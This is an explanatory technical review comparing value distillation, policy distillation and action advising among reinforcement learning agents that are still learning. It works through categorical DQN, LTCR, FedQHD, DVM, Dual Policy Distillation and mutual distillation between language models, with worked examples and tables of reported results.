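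For each action, the network uses a softmax to assign probabilities to a fixed list of possible returns, called atoms. Bellemare and colleagues used 51 atoms from −10 to 10, spaced 0.4 apart, and named the resulting agent C51. The Q-value is the average of the atoms, weighted by their probabilities. With only three atoms at 0, 0.5 and 1, and probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the Q-value is 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.8. The agent still picks the action with the highest Q-value.

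It learns from a step as follows:

1. It finds the action with the highest Q-value in the next state and takes the return distribution for that action.
2. It multiplies every atom by the discount factor and adds the reward it has just received. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1, the atom at 2.4 moves to 1 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 3.16.
3. The moved atoms usually fall between the fixed ones, so it divides their probability between the nearest two. The value 3.16 lies between 2.8 and 3.2, and is much closer to 3.2, which gets 90% of the probability. Anything above 10 counts as 10, and anything below −10 counts as −10.
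4. It trains the network to bring its prediction closer to this target, using KL divergence as the measure of distance.

The KL divergence from a target p to a prediction q is

D(p‖q) = Σ p_k · ln(p_k ÷ q_k)

where the sum runs over the atoms. Distillation can use the same formula with a teammate's prediction as the target. Suppose the teacher predicts (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) for the three atoms and the student predicts (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The divergence is

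0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.4) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = −0.11 − 0.14 + 0.59 = 0.34

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It would be 0 if the predictions were the same. Training pushes each of the student's outputs, before the softmax, by the difference between the two probabilities: down by 0.2 for the first two atoms and up by 0.4 for the third. These differences can never be larger than 1, whatever the size of the rewards.

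Some of the scale problem remains, because someone has to choose the range of the atoms. A range from −10 to 10 would be useless for CartPole, where good play has a return of 87, because every decent action would end up at the top atom. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that C51 often needs a new range when rewards have a different size. Peers also have to use the same atoms, or the teacher's 40th atom would represent a different return from the student's.

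KL divergence also ignores how far apart the atoms are. For example, a teacher might put 98% probability on a return of 1 and 1% on each of 0 and 0.5. A student that puts 98% on 0.5 then has the same loss as one that puts 98% on 0, if both put 1% on each remaining return, even though the first student's Q-value is much closer to the teacher's.

C51 did far better than DQN on 57 Atari games, with a median score of 178% of a human player's, against 79%. The detail in the return distribution may not be the main reason. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) kept the atoms and the same kind of loss but built each target from a single number, the ordinary Q-learning target, spread over about six neighboring atoms in a bell curve. This method, HL-Gauss, beat C51 on 60 Atari games without learning anything about the distribution of returns. When the softmax over atoms was trained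 with squared error instead, the advantage over DQN disappeared, so most of the improvement came from the loss.

The same study supports Xue and colleagues' concern about drifting targets. In an artificial task whose targets kept growing, networks trained with squared error lost more of their ability to learn new values than networks trained with the categorical loss. When Farebrother and colleagues had agents learn the values of a fixed policy, which makes the targets more stable, most of the categorical loss's advantage disappeared.

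They also used HL-Gauss for distillation, training a network to predict the chess engine Stockfish's values for moves in 10 million games. This network solved more chess puzzles than one trained with each value assigned to a single atom. Stockfish is a strong and unchanging teacher, so the result is weak evidence about peers. But it shows that a student can learn from plain Q-values if it first spreads each one over several atoms. A peer would then need to send only one number for each state and action instead of 51.

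### Untrained classifiers that teach each other

The idea of distilling between beginners comes from image classification. In ordinary distillation, a trained network teaches an untrained one. In *Deep Mutual Learning*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017) instead trained two new networks together on the same labeled images. Each network learned both to predict the correct label and to reduce the KL divergence between its predictions and the other's.

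On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a ResNet-32 network classified 69.0% of test images correctly after learning alone. Two copies that taught each other reached 71.2% and 70.8%. The table compares mutual learning with distillation from an already trained teacher. The Market-1501 scores measure how well a network finds the same person in pictures from different cameras.

| Task | Student | Other network | Student alone | Taught by the other after its training | Learning together |
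|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | Wide ResNet, 73 times larger | 69.0 | 69.5 | 70.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | MobileNet | 69.0 | 69.1 | 71.1 |
| Market-1501 | MobileNet | Inception V1 | 46.1 | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| Market-1501 | MobileNet | MobileNet | 46.1 | 45.2 | 51.3 |

An untrained peer was a better partner than a trained teacher in all four cases. The peers also did better on average as the group grew.

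Zhang and colleagues argue that the networks don't simply reinforce one another's mistakes because each also learns from the correct labels. The networks soon agree on the right label for each training image, but they started from different random weights, so they differ on which wrong labels are most plausible. Matching one another's predictions combines these estimates and makes the networks less certain overall. Zhang and colleagues believe that this helps the networks perform better on new images. When they added random noise to the weights, error rose much less in a network that had learned with a peer than in one that had learned alone.

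This would also explain why averaging the peers' predictions into a single teacher worked worse than matching each peer separately. The average was more accurate, but it assigned a higher probability to the right label, so it contained less information about the other labels.

In codistillation, a similar method, the networks first learn alone. The survey *Compression of Deep Learning Models for Text* (2020) reports that they can then learn from outdated copies of one another's predictions with little or no loss of quality. That would help agents that can communicate only occasionally. However, outdated Q-values may be less reliable than outdated image classifications, because an image's class doesn't change, while the teammate may have abandoned the policy that its old Q-values reflect.

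Reinforcement learners have no labels, so each agent builds its target from the reward and its own estimate of the next state's value. Only the reward comes from outside the agent. If two peers both undervalue an action because neither has seen where it leads, as with the beginners who left Ba and colleagues' gold mine too early, matching each other's predictions will make them agree more without correcting the error.

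### The four phases of LTCR

Xue and colleagues combined mutual learning with categorical DQN in a method called LTCR (Learning and Teaching Categorical Reinforcement). The atoms take the place of the classes, and the categorical DQN loss takes the place of the loss for predicting labels. Training has four phases:

1. **Explore.** Each agent acts in its environment and stores its experience in a private replay buffer. It also uploads the states and actions it has met, without the results, to a memory that all the agents share.
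2. **Communicate.** Each agent draws a much smaller random sample from the shared memory, computes its return distribution for every state and action in the sample, and sends these to its teammates.
3. **Digest.** Each agent trains its network to reduce the KL divergence between its teammates' distributions and its own.
4. **Revisit.** Each agent goes back to its private buffer and trains with the ordinary categorical DQN loss.

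The agents then repeat the last three phases. The ratio of revisit steps to digest steps, such as 9:1, determines how much they learn from their own experience and how much from one another.

In AdHocTD and PSAF, agents compare or estimate their experience before they exchange anything. LTCR has no such rule. Every agent is both teacher and student for every state in the random sample, whether or not it has visited that state.

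Suppose B knows a state well and predicts (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) for atoms at 0, 0.5 and 1, while A has never visited it and predicts (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). Their Q-values are 0.8 and 0.5. If each moves halfway toward the other, both end up at (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), with a Q-value of 0.65. A's estimate improves, but B's gets worse. B can correct its estimate in the revisit phase, which may be one reason to make that phase much longer. Weighting agents by their visits, as Woo and colleagues did when they merged Q-tables, would have protected B's estimate.

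Xue and colleagues also point out that each agent builds its targets with its own network, so the agents don't share targets as classifiers do. They suggest averaging the target distributions to make training more stable. Zhang and colleagues found that averaging made peers worse teachers, but their peers also had true labels, so the result may not apply here.

### From CartPole to Space Battle

Xue and colleagues compared LTCR with categorical DQN agents that learned independently. In the single-player games, two peers practiced the same game and exchanged predictions.

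The CartPole experiments used ratios of 9:1, 7:3 and 5:5 over 100,000 frames. Every agent eventually learned to balance the pole, including those that learned alone. The 9:1 peers improved much faster than the independent learners, and peers at all three ratios had steadier scores late in training. The return distributions of the 9:1 peers also changed less than those of an independent learner between frames 20,000 and 21,000 and between 40,000 and 41,000.

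In the Atari game Zaxxon, the 9:1 peers learned faster over 4 million frames and generally had higher scores, but Xue and colleagues report the scores only as learning curves. In Phoenix, another Atari game, they tested the agents every 5,000 frames for 2 million frames. The two peers averaged 184 and 167 points, which were 18% and 7% higher than the independent agent's average of 156. The two peers differed by 17 points, more than the 11 points by which the weaker one beat the independent agent. Xue and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between runs, so the Phoenix result could be due to chance.

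A single lucky game could account for the peers' higher top scores in Phoenix (2,180 and 2,740, against 1,570), because each score is the best of 400 tests in a game where the average was below 200. Training was also short compared with that of Bellemare and colleagues, who trained their Atari agents for up to 200 million frames, so the results cover only the very beginning of learning.

The largest gains came in Space Battle, a simulated fight between two teams of ships. Each agent can turn left or right, move, or fire. It observes six kinds of information, including its position, fuel, missiles and health. The table shows average rewards and the highest moving averages, with the gains calculated from the rewards.

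| Team size | Average, alone | Average, 9:1 LTCR | Gain | Highest, alone | Highest, 9:1 LTCR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.75 | 40.3 | 497% | 13.51 | 55.6 | 312% |
| 3 | 10.4 | 35.3 | 239% | 17.9 | 64.2 | 259% |
| 4 | 8.75 | 27.3 | 212% | 10.9 | 36.2 | 232% |

Xue and colleagues report a 393% gain in average reward for pairs, which doesn't match the rewards they report, so either the percentage or one of the rewards is wrong. A reward of 33.3 for LTCR would give exactly 393%, so the printed 40.3 may be a misprint. The other five percentages are correct. LTCR's lead is large either way, but with a reward of 33.3, pairs would no longer have a higher average than teams of three.

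The percentages are so high partly because the independent agents hardly learned the game and rarely fired at the enemy. Distillation could plausibly help here, since one agent that discovers the value of firing can pass it on to its teammates, but advice to fire at the right moment might have had the same effect. Xue and colleagues argue that knowledge is hard to express efficiently through action advising, yet they did not compare LTCR with AdHocTD, LeCTR or any other advising method, or with a team that simply shared its recorded experience. The experiments therefore show that LTCR can be better than not communicating, but not that communicating return distributions is better than communicating actions.

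### When both peers are moving

Xue and colleagues say that LTCR is guaranteed to converge. Their argument replaces the neural network with a linear model, whose predictions are weighted sums of fixed features of the state and action. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) had studied such models for return distributions, and they follow it in allowing outputs that aren't proper probabilities. They then apply a theorem about distillation by Phuong and Lampert, under which the student's weights approach the teacher's if the student starts with zero weights and learns in sufficiently small steps.

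This shows that a linear student can copy a fixed linear teacher. In LTCR, however, the networks are deep and both agents are students, so each one's target changes while it trains. Each agent's predictions also change between digest phases as it learns from its own buffer. Even if the agents converged on the same predictions, those predictions could be wrong. In the earlier example, A and B would agree on a Q-value of 0.65 when the true value was 0.8.

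The ordinary categorical DQN loss doesn't supply the missing guarantee. Bellemare and colleagues proved that when an agent always updates toward its best action, its Q-values converge under idealized conditions, but its return distributions may not. Suppose one action always earns 0 and another earns 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have a Q-value of 0, so the agent can keep switching between them, changing the predicted distribution each time. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later gave convergence results for agents that learn from samples and keep their distributions in a table, but these don't cover Xue and colleagues' agents, which use deep networks.

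The same example creates a problem for distillation. If A prefers the safe action and B the gamble, their policies are equally good and their Q-values are the same, but LTCR would still train each agent toward the other's return distribution. The distribution halfway between them has a 50% chance of 0 and a 25% chance each of 1 and −1, which neither action produces.

Xue and colleagues measured the KL divergence between peers in CartPole. It rose early in training, when the agents were learning from different experiences, then fell to almost zero. They attribute the fall to distillation, which is probably right. But two agents that each learned the correct values alone would also end up with similar distributions, and the measurement includes no independently trained pair for comparison.

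Once the peers' value functions are nearly identical, the peers have little left to teach each other. By then they act at random only 1% of the time, so they also tend to choose the same actions and collect increasingly similar experience. Xue and colleagues write that 9:1 peers can explore separately while learning from each other, but the near-zero divergence suggests that this applies mainly to the early stages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that mutual learning makes networks more alike, but they accept this because they need only one good classifier, which can be any network in the group. The similarity is a bigger problem for a team whose members need different roles. In the hallway, distillation would draw A and B toward the same end, as copying Q-values would.

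*Policy Distillation and Value Matching in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) goes further and removes the differences between agents at each merge by distilling their policies into one network and giving every agent a copy.

The 9:1 ratio had the least distillation of the three and worked best. Loss of diversity may be part of the reason. With more digest steps, agents also spend more of their training on predictions that may be out of date or come from a teammate with no experience of the state. Xue and colleagues did not test 19:1 or 99:1, so the best amount of distillation could be lower still. They also did not try stopping distillation once the peers agreed, or starting it only after a period of learning alone, as in codistillation.

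### Testing the "dark knowledge" explanation

Xue and colleagues attribute LTCR's results partly to dark knowledge, a term from image classification for the information in a teacher's probabilities for wrong answers. If a teacher network labels a picture of a cat as 90% "cat", 9% "lynx" and 1% "truck", the student also learns that cats look more like lynxes than trucks. They did not test this explanation experimentally, and left where dark knowledge comes from in reinforcement learning to future work.

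*Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on image classifiers, using students with the same design as their teachers. One group of students learned from the teacher's full probabilities. A second group learned from the same probabilities, but with all except the highest shuffled among the remaining classes, so that "truck" might get the 9% meant for "lynx". A third group learned from the true labels alone but gave more weight to images about which the teacher was confident.

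Across four sizes of network on CIFAR-100, students trained on the full probabilities had error rates about 1 percentage point lower than their teachers' on average. The improvement was 0.38 points with shuffled probabilities and 0.11 with confidence weights alone. So more than half of the benefit depended on which wrong answers had higher probabilities in the teacher's output, but over a third remained without that information. *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation* (2020) adds stricter controls for the confidence weights, such as swapping them between images or replacing them with random numbers.

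The shuffling test wouldn't work for return distributions. Shuffling the probabilities below a classifier's top class leaves its answer unchanged, but an agent's Q-value depends on the probability of every atom. If the teacher predicts (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) for returns of 0, 0.5 and 1, swapping the first two probabilities lowers the Q-value from 0.8 to 0.75. A fair test would have to change the shape of the distribution but keep its mean. For example, (0.2, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.6) also have a Q-value of 0.8.

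Distillation might also help by making the network less likely to overfit, whatever the teacher knows. *Representation Convergence* (2025) presents evidence for this in agents that distill policies to each other. It concludes that mutual distillation makes agents less sensitive to irrelevant features in their observations, which helps them in situations they haven't trained on.

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing what LTCR's students receive in the digest phase:

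| What the student receives | What it would mean if this worked as well as LTCR |
|---|---|
| The teammate's Q-values, spread over neighboring atoms as in HL-Gauss | The shape of the return distribution adds nothing |
| The teammate's distributions, assigned to the wrong states and actions | The benefit doesn't come from anything the teammate knows about particular states |
| Distributions from an earlier copy of the student's own network | The benefit doesn't come from the teammate's different experience |
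| No distributions, but the same total number of training steps | The benefit comes from extra training |

Farebrother and colleagues' results make the first outcome fairly likely, since HL-Gauss did better than C51 without modeling the distribution. But they tested single agents learning from their own targets, and a teammate's distribution may contain useful information that an agent's own doesn't.

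### Fitting a teammate's values in one calculation

Since then, most work on distillation between agents has distilled policies or relied on experts. *KD-MARL* (2026), for example, trains small agents to imitate a team of experts, and in *FedHPD* (2025), agents with different designs share what they have learned through their policies. Hou and colleagues' FedQHD, published in May 2026, shares values between agents that are all still learning.

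The agents practice separately in the same kind of environment. Each passes its observations through a large set of fixed, random functions and learns only how to weight the results, so its Q-values are weighted sums. An agent can therefore fit new Q-values exactly, without training in many small steps. A server picks 200 states from random play, and every agent sends its Q-values for all the actions in those states. The server sends back the average of the agents' Q-values for each action in each state. Each agent then calculates the weights that best fit these averages, with a penalty on large weights, and continues learning from there.

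FedQHD uses the raw Q-values that Xue and colleagues avoided. The size of the Q-values is less of a problem here because the calculation has no learning rate, so multiplying them all by 100 just multiplies the weights by 100. But the new weights replace the old ones entirely, so an agent may lose whatever it knew about states unlike the 200 in the sample.

Hou and colleagues tested groups of five agents with different random functions in four control tasks. The table shows average rewards after 600 episodes, over three runs. The second row shows DQN agents that trained step by step toward their group's averaged predictions.

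| Method | CartPole | Acrobot | LunarLander | MountainCar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 24.0 | −495.4 | −174.6 | −200.0 |
| Step-by-step distillation, with DQN | 149.4 | −89.2 | 131.4 | −174.3 |
| FedQHD | 351.1 | −102.5 | 101.5 | −162.3 |
| One learner with everyone's experience | 458.5 | −101.2 | 232.9 | −140.0 |

FedQHD did far better than learning alone, and it beat step-by-step distillation in two of the four tasks. Its runs took 1.4 to 5.9 minutes, compared with 10 to 53 minutes for step-by-step distillation. But the agents that learned alone used FedQHD's kind of model, not DQN, so the table doesn't show how much step-by-step distillation helped the DQN agents.

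A single learner trained on all the agents' experience did better than FedQHD in all four tasks, though only barely in Acrobot. Agents that can share their raw experience may therefore have little reason to distill values. Hou and colleagues designed FedQHD for agents that can't share it, because doing so would compromise privacy or require too much communication.

They also derived a limit on how far an agent's fitted values can be from the best its model could represent. The limit is most useful when the sample contains at least as many states as the agent has random functions. The main experiments did not meet this condition, since the sample had 200 states and each agent had between 500 and 10,000 functions. A separate CartPole experiment did, with four times as many states as functions, and its error shrank at close to the predicted rate as the number of functions grew.

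## Do peers learn more from distilled policies than from distilled values?

LTCR and FedQHD have peers copy one another's value functions, but an agent only needs a policy to act. A policy shows which action the agent prefers, while a value function also shows by how much and what return to expect. An agent can derive a policy from its Q-values, but not the reverse.

In policy distillation, the student trains its network until its action probabilities match the teacher's. Teachers in CCKS also send action probabilities, but as advice about the student's next step.

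### Copying expert Atari players

Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, compared the two kinds of target using expert teachers. For each of four Atari games, they trained a DQN, froze it and recorded its Q-values as it played. New networks of the same design then learned from the recordings in one of three ways:

- **Q-values:** the student reduces the squared difference between its Q-values and the teacher's.
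- **Best action:** the student learns to predict the action the teacher values most.
- **Action preferences:** the teacher's Q-values become probabilities through a softmax with a temperature of 0.01, and the student reduces the KL divergence between these probabilities and its own.

The table shows each student's score as a percentage of its teacher's.

| Game | Q-values | Best action | Action preferences |
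|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 34% | 78% | 95% |
| Freeway | 99% | 101% | 104% |
| Pong | 94% | 95% | 101% |
| Q*bert | 122% | 148% | 155% |

Action preferences worked best in every game and Q-values worst, although the students trained on Q-values did reduce their squared error. Rusu and colleagues explain that the best choice often depends on a tiny difference in value. Suppose the teacher values "up" at 2.01 and "down" at 2.00. A student that swaps the two values picks the wrong action with a squared error of only 0.0002, while a student that puts both 0.5 too low picks the right action with an error of 0.5, 2,500 times as large. With a temperature of 0.01, the teacher's probabilities for the two actions are 73% and 27%, a much clearer signal. LTCR's return distributions may not solve this problem, because two actions with nearly equal returns can have nearly equal distributions.

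This result may not carry over to peers, for two reasons. The first is that such a low temperature also magnifies a beginner's errors. If two untested Q-values differ by 0.05 by chance, the softmax gives the higher one a probability of 99.3%, so the student would copy a random preference as if it were a firm one. Rusu and colleagues similarly warn that copying only the best action could amplify the noise in a teacher's learning unless the teacher is optimal.

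The other difference is that their students only had to play, whereas a peer has to keep learning from rewards. Q-learning updates depend on the value of the next state, which a student trained on action preferences hasn't learned.

### When teammates keep learning

Wadhwania, Kim and colleagues tested what happens when agents continue to learn after distillation, in *Policy Distillation and Value Matching in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents keep policies and values in separate networks. An actor chooses the actions, and a critic estimates the return and tells the actor which actions to favor. During training, each critic receives the whole team's observations and actions. The method, called DVM (distillation with value matching), combines what the agents have learned as follows:

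1. A new actor learns to match every agent's action probabilities, using KL divergence. For each agent, it trains only on observations from that agent's replay buffer, so agents teach only about places they have visited.
2. A new critic learns the values of the states the team has met, and learns to give the same value to any state that differs only in which agent is where.
3. All the agents replace their networks with the new ones and continue learning.

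The second step is value matching. For a team's observations o, its loss is

L = Σ (V(o) − V₀(X))²

where V is the old critic, V₀ is the new one, and the sum runs over every arrangement X of the same observations among the agents. Suppose the old critic values a state at 5 when agent 1 is in the lower left and agent 2 in the upper right. If the new critic values the swapped state at 2, that state adds (5 − 2)² = 9 to the loss, even if the team has never been in it. With four agents, each state the team visits provides a target for 24 arrangements.

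Wadhwania and colleagues say it would be wrong to describe value matching as distilling value functions. Each critic already has the whole team's information, so an agent could do value matching with its own critic alone. It trains the critic to treat the agents as interchangeable, rather than passing one agent's estimates to another.

In one set of experiments, two to four agents had to cover as many targets as there were agents. Each agent first trained from a fixed quarter of the area. After DVM, the agents swapped quarters or, in the four-agent version, started in a random arrangement. In another experiment, two pairs learned to push a box in opposite directions. One agent from each pair then formed a new team, which had to push the box to either of the old targets or to a new one.

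Over ten runs of each experiment, DVM did better than distillation or value matching alone. Distillation alone often failed because the old critic had poor estimates for the new starting positions and pulled the actor away from its distilled policy. With four agents and continuous movement, distillation alone was only marginally better than sharing nothing. Value matching alone did quite well in the target-covering tasks, and the researchers suspect that updating the critic matters far more than distilling the actor when learning continues. In the box task, however, distillation alone and value matching alone did about equally well.

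These agents trained first, merged their knowledge once, and then continued training. Wadhwania and colleagues left continual sharing to future work. Value matching also requires that observations look the same when two agents trade places, so the researchers changed the simulator to meet this requirement.

Because these agents share one environment, their policies must also work together. In the target-covering tasks, as in Spread, a single policy can send agents to different targets because each agent observes where the others are. In the hallway, however, the distilled policy would choose left or right with equal probability wherever A and B disagree. A better critic wouldn't solve this, because the actor's input doesn't show which agent it is controlling.

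### Copying only where the peer seems better

The coordination problem disappears if each peer practices in its own copy of the task. Lai, Zha and colleagues, in *Dual Policy Distillation* (2020), trained two learners this way, starting from different random weights. To limit how many mistakes the learners pass on, each should copy the other only in states where the other expects a higher return. The rule uses the difference

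ξ(s) = V_peer(s) − V_own(s)

where V(s) is the return a learner would get from state s by following its own policy. If ξ(s) is above 0, the learner copies the peer's action in that state. Otherwise it keeps its own.

For example, suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for crossing a bridge and then opening a door. Learner A always crosses the bridge but opens the door only half the time. Learner B crosses only 20% of the time but always opens the door. Ignoring discounting, their values are:

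| Policy | At the bridge | At the door |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 |
| Following the learner with the higher value | 1 | 1 |

The combined policy follows A across the bridge and B through the door, so it always succeeds. Lai and colleagues prove that such a policy is never worse than either learner in any state. They argue that following the better learner in the current state for one step, then switching if the other has a higher value in the next state, cannot lower the expected return. Repeating this at every later step gives the combined policy.

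The combined policy isn't always the best mixture of the two, because a state's value depends on everything that follows as well as on the next action. If B crossed the bridge 80% of the time, its value there would be 0.8, compared with A's 0.5. A would then copy B at the bridge, although A is better at crossing it, and the combined policy would succeed 80% of the time instead of always.

The proof also requires exact values, while the learners have only estimates from neural networks. A learner compares values in states from its peer's buffer, some of which it may never have visited. Suppose A's true value in some state is 0.6 and B's is 0.5, but the networks estimate 0.5 and 0.55. A then copies a worse policy, and B ignores a better one. In preliminary experiments, the strict rule misclassified many states and led to poorer performance.

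Lai and colleagues therefore replaced it with a gradual weight. Each learner reduces

J = average of D(s) × exp(α · ξ(s))

over states from the peer's buffer. D(s) is the squared difference between the two learners' actions, and α sets how much the value estimates count. With α = 1, A copies B with a weight of exp(0.05) = 1.05 in the example above. With the correct values, the weight would be exp(−0.1) = 0.90, so the error makes little difference.

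But under the gradual rule, a learner copies its peer everywhere to some extent, even where the peer is worse. The rule is hardly selective when the differences in value are small, and it can exaggerate errors when they are large. In a walking task, Q-values ran into the hundreds. If α were 0.1 and B overestimated the value of every state by 50, the error would multiply A's weight for copying B by 148 and cut B's weight for copying A to less than 1% of what it should be. The gradual rule reduces the harm from small random errors, but it doesn't protect a learner from a peer that consistently overestimates its own returns.

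Lai and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots. With PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, two learners with 10 million steps each had average returns 2% to 4% higher than one learner with 20 million. These differences are within the variation between the five runs. The highest returns rose by about 10% in three tasks and by 58% in HalfCheetah, where the highest returns without distillation varied greatly from run to run. With DDPG, another algorithm, the highest returns rose by more than 10% for the same total practice.

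These comparisons don't show that the selection rule helped, because they include no pair that copied each other equally in all states. The learners also became very similar. In the walking task, the average distance between their actions fell from 0.43 early in training to about 0.3 later, compared with 2.3 to 2.7 for two learners that trained separately with DDPG. As in LTCR, peers this similar may have little left to teach each other.

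### Peers that practice under different conditions

Training peers in different conditions is one way to ensure that they have something to teach each other. Robot designers often vary the wind, gravity, friction and weight in a simulator so that a policy will also work in conditions it wasn't trained in. But if the conditions vary too much, a single learner gets conflicting signals and may not learn the task.

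Zhao and Hospedales (2020), in *Robust Domain Randomised Reinforcement Learning through Peer-to-Peer Distillation*, used two learners instead. In each round, each learner practices under its own random conditions and reduces

L = L_PPO + α · D(own policy‖peer's policy)

where L_PPO is the ordinary learning loss and D is the KL divergence in states the learner has reached itself. Practicing on its own states may help the student. With trained teachers, *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) found that students recovered the teacher's performance in about a third as many steps when they generated the experience themselves instead of using the teacher's.

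The learners distill their policies but keep their critics private. This makes sense because values averaged across different environments may suit none of them, while a robot's best next movement might be nearly the same in a headwind as in still air. Zhao and Hospedales did not test whether sharing critics would do harm.

In five simulated robot tasks, with eight runs each, the peers generally ended with higher returns than a single PPO learner with the same total practice. They also generally did better than methods that distill several learners into a central policy. In tests under new conditions, the single learner's returns fell quickly once the variety of training conditions passed about half the experiment's maximum, while the peers' returns stayed stable well beyond that point. Some of their lead over the single learner may come from tuning, since Zhao and Hospedales tried 25 combinations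 of settings for the peers and five for the single learner.

In *Representation Convergence*, Xie, Cao and colleagues found large gains in video games. Two PPO agents played 500 generated levels of a game while distilling their policies into each other. The researchers then tested them on the game's full range of levels. The table shows average scores in four games. The weight determines how strongly the agents copied each other.

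| Weight of distillation | Bigfish | Chaser | Dodgeball | Fruitbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| Low (0.1) | 9.9 | 4.4 | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| Medium | 16.1 | 5.7 | 13.2 | 11.3 |
| High (10) | 7.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 8.5 |

A single agent with twice the network size, batch size and practice did not match the peers, so extra resources alone don't explain the result. Xie and colleagues argue that peers correct each other's false associations. If the coin is always on the right in agent A's red levels but can be on either side in agent B's, matching B keeps A from learning to go right whenever the background is red. To test what the agents had learned, the researchers froze the layers that process the image and trained a new output layer. In Bigfish, the new layer scored 22.7 with a peer-trained agent's frozen layers and 0.2 with an ordinary agent's.

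The benefit here is better performance in unfamiliar levels, not faster learning of the original levels. Value distillation might have a similar effect, but the study did not include it.

*Online Policy Distillation with Decision-Attention* (2024) extended mutual distillation to three learners with no trained teacher. Each learns from the other two's decisions and from the features inside their networks.

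### Language models as peers

Recent work has applied mutual distillation to language models, whose actions are tokens, the short pieces of text they produce one at a time. In *Co-Evolving Policy Distillation* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of one model specialize in different skills, such as reasoning about text and reasoning about images. Training alternates between two phases. In one phase, each copy learns from rewards on its own kind of problem. In the other, it attempts its peer's problems and trains to match the peer's probabilities for every next token.

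Gu and colleagues argue that peers should teach each other throughout training because a teacher that has changed too much becomes hard to copy. They tested this by distilling a fixed expert into different students and comparing each student's ten most likely next tokens with the expert's. Students that shared more of these tokens with the expert gained more from distillation, with a correlation of 0.89. In their method, peers learn different things by practicing separately, and regular distillation keeps them similar enough to learn from each other.

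The resulting model beat a model trained on all the problems together, a model distilled from fully trained experts, and even the specialists in their own fields. Gu and colleagues also found that distilling in both directions worked better than distilling in only one.

Many current methods for training language models with rewards don't use a critic, so these peers have no value functions to distill. In Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, each model answers a math problem five times and learns to favor answers that score above the group's average. The researchers compared three things that two different models could share during training:

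- **All answers:** each model also trains on everything its peer wrote. This lowered average accuracy, because the weaker model struggled to learn from answers so unlike its own.
- **Rewards only:** each model judges its answers partly by how well its peer did. Through most of training, this did as well as separate training or better.
- **Correct answers when needed:** if all five of a model's answers are wrong and its peer has a correct one, the model also trains to reproduce that answer. This worked best, although each method had only one run.

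Liu and colleagues call the use of pooled rewards "value-level" sharing, although it doesn't involve a value function. From pooled rewards, a model can learn that its answers were poor, but not what a good answer looks like. They distinguish the third method from distillation because the model copies a checked answer instead of matching its peer's probabilities. This method resembles Lai and colleagues' selection rule, with an answer checker in place of uncertain value estimates. The checker avoids the misclassification problem, but the method only works for tasks where a program can check the result.

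Peers can also exchange explanations. In *Be My Tutor* (2026), two models take turns as tutor and student, with the tutor writing feedback on the student's answers. The student then trains to answer as it would if it could see the feedback and, where available, one of its own correct answers. The tutor's feedback therefore shapes the training target, but the target still comes from the student's own model.

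### Acting well and continuing to learn

None of these experiments compares distilled policies with distilled values among untrained peers under otherwise equal conditions. Rusu and colleagues made the most direct comparison and found that distilling policies worked better, but their teachers were experts. Wadhwania and colleagues found that value matching could matter more than policy distillation, but their agents had already trained, and the method didn't pass one agent's values to another.

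The two results are compatible because the students had different jobs. A student that only has to act can do without values, but one that keeps learning needs a critic that fits its new policy, because a mismatched critic may undo what the student copied. Peers always keep learning, so Rusu and colleagues' result is weak evidence that they should share policies alone.

Policies have an advantage over values when peers practice under different conditions, since the best action can stay the same while the expected return changes. But a policy doesn't show whether it is worth copying. An expert and a confident beginner may both give an action a probability of 90%. Lai and colleagues' learners therefore use value estimates to choose between policies, which makes the method only as reliable as those estimates.

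A direct test would start two untrained actor-critic agents on the same task and have them distill their actors, their critics, both or neither into each other. The agents would need to be tested both in separate copies of the task and in a shared environment, because a policy or value function that helps an agent learn alone can lead two teammates to take the same role.

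## How do advice and distillation compare in cost, assumptions and results?

Researchers have tested action advising and value distillation on different tasks, with different learners and against different baselines, so we can't tell from the published scores which works better. We can more easily compare what each method requires of the agents. The table also includes two simpler ways to spread knowledge in a team, which are sharing recorded experience and having all agents use one network.

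| Method | What agents send | What they must have in common | What the student must be able to do | How an error spreads | Different actions or goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action advice | One action | Actions, and observations the teacher can interpret | Learn from an action it didn't choose | Through one bad move, unless the student stores the advice | Only a teacher that learns what to advise can cope with different actions; different goals make advice misleading |
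| Q-value sharing | The value of one action | Actions, rewards, discount factor and roles | Replace one entry in a table | The wrong value stays until experience corrects it, and can raise the values of earlier moves | A different reward scale is enough to distort the values |
| Value distillation | Predicted returns for a sample of states and actions | As for Q-value sharing, plus the same atoms if agents predict distributions | Train a network toward the predictions | Through the student's network to similar states, then on to other peers | As for Q-value sharing |
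| Policy distillation | Action probabilities for a sample of states | Actions and goals | Train a network toward the probabilities | As for value distillation | Copes with different physics better than values do, but not with different goals |
| Experience sharing | State, action, reward and next state | Observations, actions and rewards, and an environment that responds to every agent in the same way | Learn off-policy, usually from a replay buffer | The sender's wrong estimates don't travel, but outdated records can mislead | A student with a different goal has to recalculate the rewards |
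| Parameter sharing | Experience to a central learner, which returns network weights | One network | Run the network | Every agent has the error at once | The network needs an input for each agent's role or goal |

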